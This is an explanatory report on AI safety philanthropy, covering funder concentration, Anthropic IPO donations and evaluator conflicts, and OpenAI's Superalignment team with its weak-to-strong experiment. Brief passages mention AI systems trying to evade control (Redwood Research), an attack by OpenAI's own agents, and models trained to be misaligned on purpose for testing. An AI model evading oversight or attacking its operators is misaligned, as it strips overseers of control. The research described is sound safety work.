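- **Some money appears twice.** Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot, which trains newcomers to AI safety, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $2.8 million through Manifund this year, out of the $7 million that Manifund has passed on. Most of the repeats are in the smaller funders' rows, so removing them would raise Coefficient Giving's share slightly.
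- **Some money is for other causes.** Manifund describes the $1 billion as Coefficient Giving's budget for all catastrophic risks. If $150 million of it were for biosecurity, its share would be 50% and the index about 2,950. But Coefficient Giving's September post counts biosecurity separately, so the $1 billion may be for AI alone. The smaller funders have the same problem. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the AI portion of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million at about $29 million.
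- **Some donors are missing.** Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, as much as Manifund's list shows for the following year, by which time Coefficient Giving had doubled its spending. The ratio is rough, but it suggests that the list omits a good deal.
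- **Companies and governments are missing too.** They employ nearly a quarter of the technical researchers on McAleese's list. The index describes the funding of nonprofits and of some university groups, and says little about a safety team at Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute.

Counting by ultimate donor makes the field look more concentrated. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post to which Coefficient Giving staff contributed, puts AI grants from Good Ventures alone at about $1 billion for 2026. Moskovitz also supplied $29.03 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round that year. Moving this sum from the fund's row to his and Tuna's raises their share to almost 56% and the index to about 3,460. Adding the roughly $5 million he planned to put into Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking, raises the index to about 3,490.

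These changes are small, but they affect what a second funder protects against. A group that Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where other people will assess it. But if Moskovitz loses his fortune or his interest in AI safety, both sources shrink. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was also advising more than 20 other AI safety donors, so its staff's opinions affect money that Moskovitz and Tuna do not own.

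### Good Ventures narrows its giving in 2024

In mid-2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new causes. The exits accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Five percent of Open Philanthropy's 2023 giving across all causes was roughly $38 million. Good Ventures had already told the affected grantees, and it said the decision did not reflect on the value of their work.

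The announcement did not list the areas, so grantees and other donors worked out what they were through public discussion. They included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that had measured the fall in trust after FTX, was affected. Good Ventures had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, according to a contributor to the online discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* The Navigation Fund, another foundation, promised to support Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026. The organisation's other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding, and its digital minds work had some money but no long-term commitment.

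For AI safety, the most important grantee affected was probably Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, another participant reported that Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, had said it was cut off from Good Ventures' money. Lightcone was then also facing the FTX estate's claim. It had lost both of the field's large funders within two years, for unrelated reasons.

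Moskovitz said in the ensuing discussion that money was not the main constraint. He might have to defend any grant, and he had limited time and energy to defend work that did not convince him. He preferred that donors who felt strongly about such areas take them over. He also accepted that his decisions had unintentionally made people more cautious about what they said and did. When FTX arrived, he had thought he would no longer be the field's only large donor, and its collapse left him preoccupied with finding others. Open Philanthropy called the reliance on one funder a structural risk.

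By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, and was considering some right-of-centre AI policy groups case by case. The withdrawal from these areas had lasted a little over a year, so a researcher with six months' savings would have had to find other work long before it ended.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller, but it mattered to people too new to the field for a large funder to notice. It began in 2017 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and specialised in grants of $10,000 to $150,000, many to individuals. Until 2024 it gave $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million. Its managers closed it in August 2026.

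*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the closure announcement, gives several reasons. Other funders had set up programmes for small grants, and the managers, most of whom had other jobs in AI safety, saw better uses for their time. They were also tired of institutional friction. The grants that most excited them often went to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, all of which created legal work and reputational risk for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The manager who wrote the announcement had been adjusting which grants to consider to suit the host, and thought its caution reasonable. Lack of money was not among the reasons, and about $3.7 million remained.

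The managers set aside $2.8 million of this for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where some of the managers would help choose the grants. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism houses and Lowe Lundin runs. The managers chose not to pass on the old fund's name because they thought its record reflected particular people's judgement and a new team should build its own record.

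*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises early-stage funding that is fast and tolerant of failure. By November, none of the fund's grants were public. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* shows the effect on ordinary donors. The organization, which recommends charities and funds to the public, could not apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one. It also lost another option at about the same time because Longview was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund.

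Newcomers looking for funding had a better option than in 2022. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, which began in May 2026, had gone to 95 people by November and totalled $5.7 million, about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund used to give in a year. In September, Coefficient Giving also transferred its own career-change programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's function therefore moved elsewhere, but some of its independence was lost, because Coefficient Giving's three-year grant is more than a third of the $71 million that BlueDot has raised.

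Even the Long-Term Future Fund once relied on money from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki reproduces an earlier statement in which staff at both organisations said that they wanted to end this reliance and that the fund's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's disputed 2026 round

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The fund uses an unusual method called the S-process. Several part-time recommenders assess the applications and draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good each additional dollar would do. Software turns the curves into proposed grants. The funder then decides how much weight to give each recommender. This lets recommenders with different views each get their favourite projects funded while the funder stays in control.

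When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 rounds, it named Tallinn as the only funder and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all of them. Moskovitz then joined, and the main round alone recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, with Tallinn to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz the rest. Tallinn's share was almost exactly the size of the whole 2025 round, so the growth came from Moskovitz.

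Before the results came out, one of the recommenders described other problems with the round in *SFF is very suboptimal*. Applicants waited five months from the deadline for a decision. Recommenders, many of them new to the task, had to sort through 150 to 200 long applications with software that sometimes lost their notes. The curves were easy to get wrong. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed some of them only after a colleague objected. The critic still thought the fund did more good than harm, and that its grants achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget. The fund's organisers replied, correcting some details and pointing out that urgent applicants had a faster route, which had approved over $8 million in April and May.

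A more serious dispute concerned which grants the organisers would allow. The company that runs the fund, Survival and Flourishing Corp, can refuse to process a grant it considers too risky, even when recommenders want it. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that this panel was only advisory, but that early messages to recommenders had wrongly said it could veto grants. The company wanted opinions from groups working in the same area as each grant, which know the subject well but may also compete with the applicant for money.

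Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a "backlash from some Evaluators". Some applications that evaluators recommended received no grant through the fund. The company said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Three days after publishing the results, the fund withdrew one researcher's grant over public statements it found objectionable.

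There are defensible reasons for such limits, but applicants who wanted an alternative to Good Ventures and its concern about what it might have to defend found a similar concern at the next funder. Habryka's Lightcone Commons aims to run the same kind of process faster, with shorter applications and, eventually, monthly rounds. Its first round was expected to distribute about $45 million, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were again among the funders.

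### Whether the field needs several large funders

People who want several large funders argue first that if one programme officer's decision can close an organisation, its leaders will plan around what that officer is likely to think. They also argue that a small foundation does little harm by overlooking a promising line of research, but when the main funder overlooks it, hardly anyone works on it. And a scandal or market crash that hits the main funder also affects everyone it supports.

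One organisation will also seldom handle both large and small grants well. Checking a $100 million grant takes lawyers, budgets and months of planning, while a $20,000 grant to a student may need an hour's thought and an answer within a week. Coefficient Giving seems to agree, since it passed its career grants to BlueDot.

Coefficient Giving itself made much of the case for more funders in its October 2025 appeal. Good Ventures was not well placed to support some good projects, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. European policy groups gain credibility from European donors. Many leading grantees also wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group caps its largest funder at half its budget, each extra dollar from other donors lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures, or 67 cents if the cap is 40%.

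For these reasons, Coefficient Giving estimated that grants it could recommend to other donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The estimate is Coefficient Giving's own judgement, and it was trying to attract donors. But a funder has little reason to invent a claim that makes its main donor's money look less effective, and the claim fits the exclusions of 2024.

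A useful test of overconcentration is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. The result can differ from the HHI, because 50 new donors giving $1 million each would lower the index, but none of them could become a large organisation's majority funder.

Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems even if they try to evade control, is a good example. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. That is at least $35 million a year, and a replacement majority funder would have to give about half of that, or $17.5 million. Macroscopic's largest grants are $15 million, and Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe. The OpenAI Foundation could afford it, but Redwood's chief scientist recently helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's own agents, and such work would lose credibility if OpenAI's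 foundation paid for most of it. That leaves Longview, which would have to commit about 9% of the money it hopes to direct in 2026. The same amount would have been 29% of the money it directed in 2025.

Someone who needs $50,000 for six months' research has far more choice of funders than a large organisation does. BlueDot, the Transformative AI Fund, Manifund and several others could each pay for the whole project. Individuals with small grants were the most exposed to losing a funder in 2022, but in 2026 some of the largest organisations have the least chance of replacing their main funder, and Coefficient Giving's bigger grants are making them larger still.

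### The case for one dominant funder

Good grantmakers are scarce, and Coefficient Giving has more of them than anyone else in AI safety. By Manifund's count, 43 of its staff work on AI-focused teams. They can follow an organisation for years and learn which promises it keeps. A critic of the Survival and Flourishing Fund complained that nobody there was responsible for doing this. New foundations would probably hire experienced people away from existing ones, so for some years the field might have more funders without having more expertise.

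Manifund's figures show almost no saving in staff from concentrating funding in one organisation. Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 people on AI safety for its $1 billion, or $13.3 million per person. The other twelve funders together have 65 people for $852 million, or $13.1 million per person. The comparison somewhat overstates the smaller funders' efficiency. Their average would be $9.7 million without the OpenAI Foundation, which has three named staff and an expected $250 million, and the count leaves out part-time recommenders. Some small funders also save work by relying on Coefficient Giving's opinion of a group. Even so, any saving from size looks modest.

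A more practical concern is that two funders may both pay for the same project, or that each may hold back because it expects the other to pay. A critic of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders said they paid too little attention to whether Good Ventures would have supported a group anyway. If it would have, the smaller funder's grant in effect saves Good Ventures money, and a project that Good Ventures would never support goes unfunded.

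The most important objection to having many funders is the unilateralist's curse. When each funder can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a project goes ahead. A project that nine funders consider dangerous will still happen if a tenth likes it. Many AI safety projects might do more harm than good. For example, publishing a method for testing dangerous abilities could also help someone develop them.

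A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a good project has a value of +1 and a harmful one −1. Each funder's estimate of a project's value includes an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the funder pays for any project it estimates to be above zero.

| Who decides | Harmful projects that get money | Good projects that get money |
|---|---|---|
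| One funder | 16% | 84% |
| Five funders, any of whom can pay | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Five funders, three of whom must agree | 3% | 97% |

Five funders deciding independently fund far more harmful projects than one does, but they also fund almost every good project that a single funder would have missed. If a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, five funders do better than one only when good proposals outnumber harmful ones by more than about 2.6 to 1. If the harm is ten times as large, the ratio has to exceed about 26 to 1. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a weak argument against a second funder for ordinary research and training, but a strong one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

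The strongest argument against a single funder is in the last row, where five funders who share their assessments and follow the majority make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one does. Real funders would gain less than those in the model, because they read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, and so tend to make the same mistakes. They would also lose some of the benefit of having a second funder, because under majority rule a researcher whose work only one funder understands gets no funding.

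A workable compromise would be for funders to decide jointly on the few proposals that could do serious harm and separately on the rest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel came close to this, with outside opinions on about 30 contested grants, but recommenders were told different things about its powers during the round. Separate funders would have to agree on the rules in advance, including who decides which proposals are dangerous enough to need a joint decision. Even then, a funder that disagreed with the others could still fund the proposal.

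## Anthropic and OpenAI wealth as the next source of safety funding

The next large donors to AI safety will probably be people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83 a share and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its staff have promised shares worth roughly $250 billion at that price to good causes. Manifund expected all AI safety philanthropy to total $1.85 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of the value of the promised shares. But nobody has publicly reserved any of these shares for AI safety, and most of them cannot be sold before 2027.

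### What Anthropic's owners have promised

The values below are share counts multiplied by $83, and the two employee rows rest partly on a press estimate.

| Promise | Value | How firm it is | When the money can move | Share for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders: 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Mostly after November 2027 | Not stated |
| Public Benefit Fund: 5% of Anthropic's shares | about $71 billion | Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable | Not stated |
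| Employees' pledges | about $20 billion | Depends on each employee | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each donor decides |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | about $46 billion | Shares reserved, but dependent on employees' gifts | As employees give | Follows the employee's gift |

The $112 billion figure for the founders comes from an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which draws on reporting by *Fortune*. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Chief executive Dario Amodei made the pledge in a January essay, arguing that people enriched by AI have a duty to deal with its economic consequences. Money given for that reason could go to relieving unemployment and poverty as easily as to safety research. One of the first expected gifts is to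 Trump Accounts, a US savings scheme for children, which the Treasury Secretary said at least one co-founder would support within weeks.

Anthropic wants its Public Benefit Fund to support things other than its own safety research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. It considers that research part of its business because the work has commercial value. Its examples of what the fund could support are large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, perhaps those whose jobs AI has disrupted. The fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political contributions, which rules out some AI policy work. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic keeps control of the shares it puts in. Each time Anthropic's value rises by half, the board may add another 2% of its shares, but doesn't have to.

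Employees' gifts are the most likely to reach AI safety. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each share that newer staff pledge. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees pledged about $23 billion, at a share price somewhat above $83. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, which also support global health and animal welfare. If a tenth of the combined pledges and match went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $660 million a year, more than a third of its expected total funding for 2026.

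That money will arrive slowly. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, often by 60 days. The Associated Press reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Some will then use donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities. Donors can't take the money back, but they can leave it in the fund for years.

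### What the OpenAI Foundation has published

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has given outsiders even less information to plan with. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a little over half of the $250 million that Manifund expects it to give in 2026. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants and offered no way to apply for funding for AI safety work.

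AI resilience is also broader than what most funders call AI safety. It covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the $130 million were split evenly among those four areas, model safety would get about $33 million. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the programme. In August the Foundation described his team as "still small", and in November it was advertising for a programme officer for model safety.

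OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid concern about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). The Foundation would therefore need a private buyer if it wanted to sell part of its stake soon.

### Separate donors with the same source of wealth

Even if thousands of Anthropic employees give to different charities, their donations will all depend on the same share price until they sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed the next day at $88.30. That drop reduced the value of the founders' pledge from about $151 billion to about $119 billion. The difference is about 17 times what Manifund expects the whole AI safety field to receive in 2026.

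Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a field's funding follows AI share prices, and these halve. Total funding falls by 30% (60% × 50%) unless donors smooth their giving, for example by basing each year's gifts on the average value of the shares over the latest three years. If prices stay at half, smoothed funding is 10% below its old level in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. The eventual cut is the same, but grantees have two more years to find other money or shrink without sudden dismissals.

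A Herfindahl–Hirschman index calculated by counting each donor separately would not show this risk. Ten equal donors produce an index of 1,000, which looks safely diverse. If six of them hold shares in the same company, counting those six as one donor raises the index to 4,000 (60² + 4 × 10²), the equivalent of two and a half equal donors.

Owning shares in different AI companies only partly protects donors, because these shares tend to fall together. Shares in Nvidia, three other chip and computing companies, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, all fell in early trading on the day after Anthropic's listing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Donors may also push Anthropic's share price down by selling. Anthropic's public offering was 980 million shares. Its prospectus allows up to 1.7 billion more to come onto the market after the results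 for 2026, and up to another 3 billion by mid-May 2027, according to the schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

Several existing funders invested in Anthropic years ago. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic also invested. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, the Associated Press reports, but the nonprofit's name is not public. It is less clear what the other three investors still hold. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in 2024. That stake was once about 8% of the company, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

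Moskovitz's fortune also began with Facebook, now Meta, which is a frontier AI developer. If much of it is still in Meta shares, a fall in AI stocks would reduce Coefficient Giving's resources just as the new donors were cutting back. The developers might freeze hiring at the same time, making it harder for people who lost nonprofit jobs to move to companies' safety teams.

There is still an argument for donors keeping AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, AI companies will probably be worth more and safety work will be more urgent, so donors would have more to give when the field needs it more. But a serious accident could lower share prices while making safety work more urgent. OpenAI's postponed listing is a mild example, since worry about safety has delayed a chance for its shareholders to sell their shares for cash.

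### Whether assessors can take shareholders' money

Selling shares early and putting the proceeds into safer investments would remove most of the volatility. This would be less help to organisations that assess AI companies, because the donor may still run or work for the company being assessed.

Anthropic's founders will keep control even if they honour their pledges in full. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, through which they direct a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, including the election of some directors. A founder can give away 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing and remain a member of the LLC, World Journal reports. An evaluator that accepted a large gift from a founder could therefore depend on someone who still has a great deal of power over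 Anthropic, despite having only a small financial interest in it.

Gifts of shares create a different conflict of interest. An evaluation group that held $10 million of a developer's stock would lose $500,000 by publishing a finding that lowered the price by 5%. The group can avoid this conflict by selling donated shares as soon as they arrive, if it is allowed to. But Anthropic pays its match in a separate class of stock, Class N. The Class N shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside the listing do not trade freely on the public market, and matched shares may have the same limits.

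Donors can affect an evaluator's work without asking for anything in return. Evaluators may soften a report because they expect to apply for funding again, and donors may prefer evaluators whose findings they find acceptable. These effects are hard to observe, and there is no good public evidence of how strong they are in AI safety. Anthropic's own governance reflects a similar concern that financial interests can affect judgment. The company says that members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who help choose its directors, hold no equity and do not share in its profits.

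Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators is less strict. In September, it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation and said both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also sending staff through Anthropic's training programme for engineers who deploy Claude, which gives it a second commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it is supposed to assess. Companies pay their own financial auditors too, but those auditors work under public standards and regulators, which AI evaluation mostly lacks.

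Coefficient Giving announced on 22 October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their funding of AI policy stays independent of any financial interest in the companies AI policy affects. The Against Malaria Foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. This approach does not address what else Moskovitz and Tuna own.

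The Astralis Foundation goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funding. But its target for 2026 is only about 5% of the total on Manifund's list, and its rule excludes most of the people likely to become large donors.

Shareholders' money seems acceptable for training newcomers or for mathematical research that has no bearing on whether a particular company looks safe. An organisation that publishes assessments of Anthropic could reasonably accept only as much from Anthropic's shareholders as it could lose without closing. A donor who has left the company and sold every share is less of a problem than a current executive, though old loyalties may last.

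### The case that new donors make the field safer

The number of people involved supports the opposite view. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and about half take part in its matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. By the estimates above, the average participant and the match would together supply about $25 million. This average is a poor guide to what any one participant could give, since early employees own far more than recent ones. Still, $25 million could replace Coefficient Giving's money at Redwood Research for a little over eight months, which few donors outside the existing foundations have been able to do.

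These employees also disagree about what matters, and no programme officer has to approve their gifts, so someone who knows a neglected researcher can pay for the work directly. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and that he expected midsize donors to matter most. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that he did not expect the organisation to "play an overwhelmingly dominant role" as giving grows.

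The field could also be better off with unstable funding than without it. Suppose new donors add $2 billion a year to today's $1.85 billion, then halve their giving. The field would still have $2.85 billion a year, 54% more than before they came. But funding would also be 26% below its peak, and organisations that hired permanent staff at the peak would have to dismiss some of them. Whether the new money makes the field less fragile depends heavily on what grantees do with it in good years. A group that puts part of each large gift into reserves can survive a fall in Anthropic's shares, while one that spends everything on growth may end up worse off than before.

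All of this assumes that the money arrives. In a widely read estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe says AI wealth could add $37 billion or more a year to philanthropy. A twentieth of that would be enough to double AI safety's income. But the estimate reflects what people intend to give, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

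## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

A safety team inside a frontier developer needs no grants, but it depends on its employer for staff, computing power and access to models. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and dissolved it less than eleven months later, in mid-May 2024, days after both its leaders resigned.

### The goal and the people

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Developers rely heavily on people to rate a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. This stops working once a model is so capable that people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to solve alignment for AI "much smarter than us" within four years, a goal the company called incredibly ambitious.

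The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To do this, the team would need to train the system on tasks too hard for people to judge, and check the result by searching for bad behaviour and inspecting the model's internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI said that solving the alignment problem included convincing other researchers that it had been solved.

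Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Leike wrote at the time that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). The team's failure therefore also put at risk the alignment capacity that OpenAI had spent years building. Other teams continued to work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

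One of the new recruits was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had resigned from the FTX Future Fund eight months earlier.

### What the promise of 20% meant

OpenAI's announcement worded its promise of computing power, or "compute", in two ways. In the opening, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute.

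OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. As the company bought more chips, that amount would become a smaller share of its total compute. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

The schedule for providing the compute was even less clear. In the *Fortune* investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quoted an unnamed source who said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

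To illustrate how much these readings differ, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year after that.

| Reading of the promise | Units in year 1 | Units over four years | Share of OpenAI's capacity in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 base, every year | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5% of the base, every year | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 1% of the base for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 2.1% |
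| A fifth of all capacity, including later purchases | 20 | 300 | 20% |

Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, the team would get 15 times as much compute as under the least generous ones. Under the back-loaded schedule, the team could have received almost nothing for its first ten months and still been unable to prove that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

It was also unclear whose work counted toward the compute pledge. If the pledge was for work on alignment in general rather than for the team, OpenAI could have counted alignment research by any of its staff. Leike said in 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", but the announcement included no total, schedule or outside check that he could cite when OpenAI set its budgets.

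### The weak-to-strong experiment

In December 2023, the team published its best-known research, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which examined what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. No superhuman AI existed to test, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman AI.

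For each task they took three measurements:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and recorded its accuracy. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They had the weak supervisor label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those labels. This was the strong student.
3. They trained the same large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This was the ceiling.

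They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on three kinds of task.

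| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | With the best added method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 standard language tasks | About half, with GPT-4 as student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Better, especially for the largest students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Better, but still far from all of it |

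The added method for the language tasks rewarded the student for trusting its own judgement. Training normally penalises a model for disagreeing with its labels. The researchers mixed in a second penalty:

total penalty = (1 − α) × disagreement with the weak labels + α × disagreement with the student's own firm guesses

A larger α lets the student disagree with its supervisor more often. The idea is that a large model already has much of the ability the task requires, and the supervisor only has to indicate which task to perform. For chess, the team instead used a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one.

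The students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned those errors.

Kahn overstates the paper by describing it as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. The experiment measured accuracy, and none of the student models resisted supervision. Burns and colleagues named two more differences from the real problem. Human mistakes may be easier for a superhuman model to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Today's large models were also trained on a great deal of human writing, so good answers to these tasks may already be easy for them to produce, which would not be true of tasks beyond human ability.

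The results were weakest on the task closest to how OpenAI trains its products. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research, which was a useful finding but far from a solution.

The team also tried to build capacity outside OpenAI. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million in funding from OpenAI, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. The team lasted only five more months, less than the length of a fellowship. At least six of the 18 people credited on the announcement had left OpenAI by the following August, including Sutskever, Leike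 and Collin Burns, so grantees lost many of the people best placed to follow their work.

### The board crisis and the requests for compute

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Fast Company Middle East notes that Leike's name was not on it. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and others who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

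Sutskever never came back to work, though he remained an employee until May. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it. They also said he was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's compute.

Sutskever's distrust of Altman predated the team. In May 2026 he testified in fellow co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives a milder account, in which he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal. In either account, his concerns began around the end of 2022, more than six months before he and Leike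 announced the team. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about Musk's grievances and did not settle whether Sutskever had been right.

Half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn anonymously gave the clearest account of the compute dispute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. The sources said the team's budget never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that senior staff routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

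Five of the sources said the team's access to compute worsened after the board crisis. One disagreed and said the team had struggled for compute from the start.

These people had grievances, and Kahn published no figures showing how much compute the team asked for or received. But they risked their jobs or their shares by talking, and Leike made the same complaint under his own name. Chips were scarce throughout the industry, and every research group wanted more. Without the refusal rate for other teams, the reports are better evidence that the team lacked compute than that OpenAI treated it worse than others.

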